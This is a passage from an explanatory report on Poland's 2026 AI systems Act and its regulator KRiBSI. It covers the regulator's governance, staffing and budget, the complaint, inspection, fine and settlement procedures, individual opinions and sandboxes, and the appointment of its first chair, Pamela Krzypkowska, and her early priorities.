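The Council's most important task is to pass the resolution that sends the Sejm a request to dismiss the chair for breaking the rules on conflicts of interest. But KRiBSI, led by the chair, appoints the Council's members, picks its head from two candidates and adopts its rules of procedure. It can also remove a member for breaching confidentiality or for a conflict of interest. Members who want another two-year term need the support of the people they are supposed to watch. This protects the chair from hostile politicians, but it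 is a weak check on actual misconduct by the chair.

### Independence, staff and money

Article 19 makes the chair, deputies and members independent in their work for KRiBSI. Article 43 extends this to staff when they act on KRiBSI's authority. As in the government bill, the Ministry of Digital Affairs provides staff and administration. The ministry's director general handles personnel matters for the unit that serves KRiBSI and must cooperate with KRiBSI's chair on them. In its memorandum, the government had described the staff as answering to the chair, but the wording of Article 43 is weaker.

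These employees still cannot decide on breaches, but they prepare the files, and four of the seven members have main jobs elsewhere and will depend heavily on those files. An employee whose career is in the ministry may hesitate over a case that embarrasses it. The Act gives the minister no right to interfere in such a case, but KRiBSI has no separate staff to turn to if its relationship with the ministry breaks down.

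If the chair dies or parliament dismisses them, the minister also decides which deputy takes over, and the Act sets no deadline for finding a permanent successor. Ministers' representatives may attend KRiBSI's meetings without a vote. The salaries of the chair and deputies come from the minister's part of the state budget, but the law fixes them at 8 and 7 times the civil service base amount, respectively, so the minister cannot cut an individual's pay as a punishment.

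The Act also caps its total annual cost to the state budget. The cap is PLN 9.30 million in 2026 and PLN 23.74 million in 2027, the first full year, then rises gradually to PLN 29.68 million in 2035. The ten-year total is about PLN 248 million. The minister monitors the spending, and if it is likely to exceed the cap, KRiBSI's chair must cut costs.

KRiBSI's work should grow when the first high-risk duties apply from December 2027, but its budget ceiling rises by only 1.8 per cent in 2028 and by about 3 per cent a year after that. The planned law on high-risk systems could bring more money. Otherwise, KRiBSI would have to supervise hospitals, banks and employers on roughly the budget it had for the bans and transparency duties. PLN 24 million a year is also unlikely to be enough to make Poland an architect of AI, as Gawkowski envisaged in his speech.

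Article 27 requires the chair to set out each year what KRiBSI needs to meet the AI Act's requirements on staff and resources. If KRiBSI falls short, the minister must act to correct this. That gives the chair a legal argument for more money, though the article sets no deadline or minimum. The law protects the chair's position well but does little to protect KRiBSI's resources. A minister who disliked KRiBSI's decisions could not dismiss the chair, but could be slow to fill vacancies.

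### What UODO received

UODO has only an observer's place on KRiBSI, which it won during the drafting, but the 2026 Act gives it several smaller roles. Article 32 lets it name one of the five people on the panel that recruits deputies, which the government bill did not. Under Article 92, it can tell KRiBSI or the companies in a regulatory sandbox what it expects of them when they process personal data, and it keeps all its powers under the GDPR. Article 49 also lets it, as one of the listed bodies that protect fundamental rights, ask KRiBSI to inspect a company.

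The duties to cooperate are more limited. Article 20 requires KRiBSI to work with UODO, but for this it cites only the AI Act's provision on personal data in sandboxes. Article 123 keeps the one-sentence duty that UODO's president had called a blank provision, with no procedure for sharing files or deciding who acts first when a case falls under both laws. UODO is not among the bodies that can propose candidates for the Social Council. The supervision of police and border systems under Article 74(8) is still left to another law.

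Parliament wrote a fuller clause for the financial supervisor, KNF, and could have done the same for UODO. Article 121 provides for KNF and KRiBSI to exchange information and documents, including confidential ones. UODO would have needed such a clause more, because KNF already has a member on KRiBSI who can follow its cases and UODO does not.

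## KRiBSI's powers and first months of work, from July 2026

KRiBSI came into existence on 11 August 2026, but it could not inspect or fine companies for its first eleven weeks. Article 127 of the 2026 Act, which Dziennik Ustaw published on 27 July, brought the law into force in three steps. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' duty to set up KRiBSI's support unit took effect on 28 July. The rules on KRiBSI's membership, the Social Council, certification bodies and regulatory sandboxes followed on 11 August. The rest, which covers complaints, inspections, proceedings, settlements, fines, court appeals and individual opinions, took effect on 28 October, three months after publication.

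The delay gave parliament time to appoint a chair before the first case could begin. It also meant that the AI Act's original bans had applied for almost 21 months, and its transparency duties for 12 weeks, before a Polish AI regulator could enforce either.

### From complaint to fine

A call-centre worker who believes that her employer uses software to judge her mood from her voice, for example, can complain to KRiBSI. The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. She does not have to show that the system has harmed her, but she must describe it, set out the facts and explain why she thinks the employer is breaking the law. She files the complaint online, or on paper if she cannot file electronically.

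The Act sets no deadline for assessing a worker's complaint. If KRiBSI finds that a breach may have occurred, it opens a case, but only the employer is a party to it. The Commissioner for Human Rights had already criticised this arrangement. The enacted chapter offers complainants even less than the draft did because it drops the clause on notifying them of progress, so any duty to keep the worker informed has to come from general administrative law.

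She might do better to take her complaint to UODO or the Social Council, because Article 58 lists requests from the Council and from official fundamental-rights bodies as separate grounds for opening a case.

KRiBSI can inspect the employer first. Inspections are remote by default and start at least seven days after the employer receives notice. Inspectors, who are Ministry employees, may demand documents, emails and access to computer systems, including cloud storage owned by another company. In that storage, the Act gives them access only to the inspected firm's own data on the subject of the inspection, and only to what the firm itself can reach. This reduces the risk to customers' files that IAB Polska had feared, but doesn't remove it, because a cloud provider under inspection must still open its own systems where they are relevant.

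Seven days' notice is a long time for software, since a company can switch off a feature in minutes. KRiBSI can skip the notice period or send inspectors to the premises if it has good reason to suspect harm to life, health, safety or fundamental rights. It could probably use this exception against an employer that uses AI to read its workers' emotions. Obstructing an inspection is an offence punishable by a fine or restriction of liberty, a sentence served outside prison.

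If inspectors find irregularities, KRiBSI issues recommendations and can open a case if the employer ignores them. It can also open a case directly, based on the complaint or the inspectors' findings.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Employer's objections to the inspection report | 14 days |
| Correcting irregularities after an inspection | Normally at least 30 days |
| Whole case | 6 months after the employer receives the order opening it |
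| Reply to a warning | 21 days |
| Removing the effects of a breach after a decision | 14 days |
| Appeal against a decision | 1 month |
| Payment of a fine | 30 days after the decision becomes final |

The six-month limit doesn't include the initial assessment, the inspection or any settlement talks, so the worker could wait much longer than six months for a result. The Act sets no penalty for KRiBSI if it exceeds the limit.

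During the case, KRiBSI can issue a warning if it reasonably suspects a breach. In the warning, it tells the employer how to comply, for instance by blocking the system or informing staff about it. If the employer does nothing, KRiBSI can order it to inform the people affected and publish the fact that it ignored the warning. If KRiBSI then establishes a breach and the two sides have not settled, it must issue a decision ordering the employer to remove the effects of the breach.

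KRiBSI must also issue a decision to impose a fine. The AI Act sets the maximum, which for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The higher of the two applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized firms. Fines go to the state budget, so KRiBSI has no financial incentive to impose more of them.

The employer can appeal to the competition and consumer protection court in Warsaw for a fee of PLN 1,000. It files the appeal through KRiBSI, which has 14 days to change its decision before the case goes to court. An appeal suspends the fine. The court can uphold the decision, annul it or replace it with its own ruling on the merits. Only KRiBSI and the employer take part in the case, so the worker cannot challenge a decision she considers too lenient.

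Article 63 provides a faster procedure for systems that pose a direct risk to life, health, safety or fundamental rights. KRiBSI has seven days from opening the case to order the operator to stop using the system or withdraw it from the market. It can make the order enforceable at once, and disobeying it is an offence.

### Settlements

A company can reduce its fine by reaching a settlement (*układ*) with KRiBSI. It must have stopped the breach, disclosed everything relevant, including who else took part, and supplied evidence. The reduction is larger if KRiBSI opened the case because of the company's own report, rather than someone else's complaint, and the company had stopped the breach before reporting it.

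The 2026 Act also allows a fine to be reduced without a settlement if the company complies with a warning within three months of receiving the fine. The table applies all three rules to a fine of PLN 1 million.

| Route | Reduction | Remaining fine (PLN) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settlement | 20 to 70 per cent | 300,000 to 800,000 |
| Settlement after the company reported itself | 30 to 90 per cent | 100,000 to 700,000 |
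| No settlement, but late compliance with a warning | 10 to 50 per cent | 500,000 to 900,000 |

A settlement can waive the penalty entirely in exceptional circumstances. In return, the company gives up its right to appeal. If the talks fail, KRiBSI can't use any new admissions the company made in them as evidence against it, which makes approaching the regulator less risky.

The percentage reductions apply to the fine that KRiBSI would have imposed without a settlement. This starting figure is the weak point because nobody appeals, so no court checks it. If it is inflated, a company could be no better off even after a large reduction, whereas a small reduction could be a good deal if the figure is low.

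The Act rules out settlements where the breach caused death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The list comes from the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident but omits one item, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The call-centre employer could therefore settle. It could promise in the settlement to compensate its staff, but the Act doesn't require this and gives the worker who complained no say.

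A company can get the reduction for late compliance even if it ignored a warning for months and acted only after KRiBSI fined it. KRiBSI can refuse the reduction, and would have good reason to if companies began to treat warnings as optional.

### Individual opinions and sandboxes

A company unsure whether its system is lawful can pay PLN 150 for an individual opinion from KRiBSI. The company describes one issue, real or planned, and gives its own reading of the law. KRiBSI has 30 days to answer, or 60 if the case is particularly complicated. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the company's reading as KRiBSI's own opinion, and the company gets its money back. The opinion binds KRiBSI and any public body it consulted, but only for the facts described.

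This benefits businesses but is risky for a new regulator with few staff, because many applications at once could produce approvals that nobody at KRiBSI has considered. The Act limits this risk somewhat. Each applicant must wait 30 days between requests, and KRiBSI can later correct or revoke a mistaken opinion, although the company doesn't suffer for having followed it in the meantime. KRiBSI can also authorise Ministry staff to issue opinions, since the ban on delegation covers only decisions and orders about breaches. That would help it meet the deadlines, but Ministry employees would then be writing answers that bind an independent regulator. KRiBSI can issue general explanations as well, and it must publish both these and the opinions without confidential details.

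KRiBSI selects participants for its regulatory sandboxes through a competition, and each sandbox lasts six to twelve months. Small and medium-sized firms take part for free, while larger ones pay up to four times the monthly minimum wage. The Act didn't adopt PARP's proposal for entry by simple notification.

Participants can receive help with compliance, or exemptions from certain listed duties, such as technical documentation and CE marking. The exemptions are of little use for now, because the listed duties concern high-risk systems and do not apply before December 2027. Their legal basis is also uncertain, because the AI Act protects participants from fines if they follow the agreed plan in good faith but does not clearly allow a national regulator to waive EU requirements.

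After finishing, a company has 90 days to request a free individual opinion on its system, which KRiBSI must issue within 14 days. If KRiBSI misses that deadline, its silence doesn't count as agreement in this case.

### Choosing the first chair

The Sejm had to amend its own rules before anyone could be nominated to chair KRiBSI. On 4 September it gave its speaker and any group of 35 members the right to nominate candidates, as Łozińska reported in *Kto pokieruje komisją ds. sztucznej inteligencji?* (2026). The transparency group Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog and 21 other organisations worried that the choice would be made out of public view. Their appeal, *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026), asked the speakers of both houses to publish the list of candidates and hold a public hearing.

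On 11 September, three days before nominations closed, Łozińska (2026) reported in *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?* that the only candidate so far was Pamela Krzypkowska, deputy director of the GovTech department at the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Krzypkowska had a hearing in the Senate on 15 September. The public could question her there but had no other candidate to compare her with. An open competition of the kind the government had dropped in 2025 might have allowed that comparison.

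The Sejm appointed her on 18 September by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026). That is 62 per cent of the votes cast, enough to meet the three-fifths threshold that opposition MPs had proposed. The Senate gave its consent on 24 September, 17 days before the deadline, avoiding the "procedural trap" it had feared.

Krzypkowska trained in mathematics, computing and philosophy and once worked for Microsoft. As director of the Ministry's research and innovation department, she was responsible for PLLuM, Poland's national language model, and for building two publicly backed AI computing centres. She also co-wrote the government's AI development policy. The Ministry's September 2025 impact assessment lists her as the contact on the substance of the AI systems bill.

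She therefore knows the law as well as anyone, but she also comes from the ministry that supplies her staff. Non-governmental organisations raised the issue of her independence at the hearing. After the Senate vote, she said she would be independent of the Ministry in her new role, according to Bankier.pl's *Polska ma "szeryfa" od AI. Senat zatwierdził szefową nowego urzędu* (2026). Her protection from dismissal makes that promise credible against political pressure, but it does less to resolve conflicts over her past work. For example, if a public office used a chatbot built on PLLuM without telling people they were talking to a machine, KRiBSI would have to judge a project that its chair once ran. The Act's recusal clause covers cases in which the chair is a party, so KRiBSI would need to rely on the general administrative code to keep her out of such a case.

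### Her first priorities

At the Senate hearing, Krzypkowska presented KRiBSI mainly as a source of legal certainty and practical help, and only secondarily as an office that punishes companies. Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026) lists her four "pillars" as legal certainty, support for institutions that develop innovations, education and cooperation. She called sandboxes a priority and wanted them to offer technical facilities and expertise that smaller firms lack. She argued that a regulator cannot check a system properly without knowing how a customer installs it.

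She said her first inspection plan would cover systems that assess emotions at work, "undressing" apps, and tools that generate child sexual abuse material. Three days later, Rzeczpospolita reported that she also wanted early inspections of deepfake labelling. These choices are sensible because the relevant rules all apply by 2 December 2026, and most of the choices involve serious harm to individuals.

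In a 30 September interview with Rzeczpospolita, *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026), Krzypkowska said she would concentrate on present risks; her main example was badly used AI deciding who gets a job. She dismissed talk of AI agents taking control as anthropomorphism and said responsibility lies with the people who build them. But the AI Act's detailed duties for recruitment systems don't apply yet, so KRiBSI can act against a recruitment tool only if it breaks a ban or a transparency rule.

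### The first weeks of work

According to the headline of the same interview, KRiBSI was already receiving its first complaints four weeks before the law's chapter on complaints procedure took effect.

By 2 November KRiBSI had announced on its website that it had launched online services, opened recruitment for the Social Council and held its first meeting, which was due by 11 November. The site had sections for complaints and individual opinions, and gave KRiBSI's address as Królewska 27 in Warsaw, which is also the Ministry's. Its news items mentioned no inspections, decisions or fines, but KRiBSI had held those powers for less than a week. Even a case opened on 28 October could lawfully run until late April 2027, so a lack of decisions in December 2026 would not indicate failure.

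The lack of deputies is a more immediate problem. Deputies could not have taken office by the start of November because KRiBSI was still looking for members of the Social Council, which has a place on the recruitment panel. December appointments were also unlikely because applicants must have at least 21 days to apply.

Until the deputies arrive, every resolution needs all five existing members, and KRiBSI needs a resolution to approve an inspection plan, issue a warning or stop a dangerous system. It can meet online or vote by correspondence, which makes it easier for members with full-time jobs elsewhere to take part. But in the urgent procedure, one member who is ill or unreachable for a week could prevent KRiBSI from acting in time.

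Krzypkowska must report to the Sejm by 31 March 2027 on KRiBSI's work in 2026. Her report has to include the results of inspections and the number of opinions and decisions issued.
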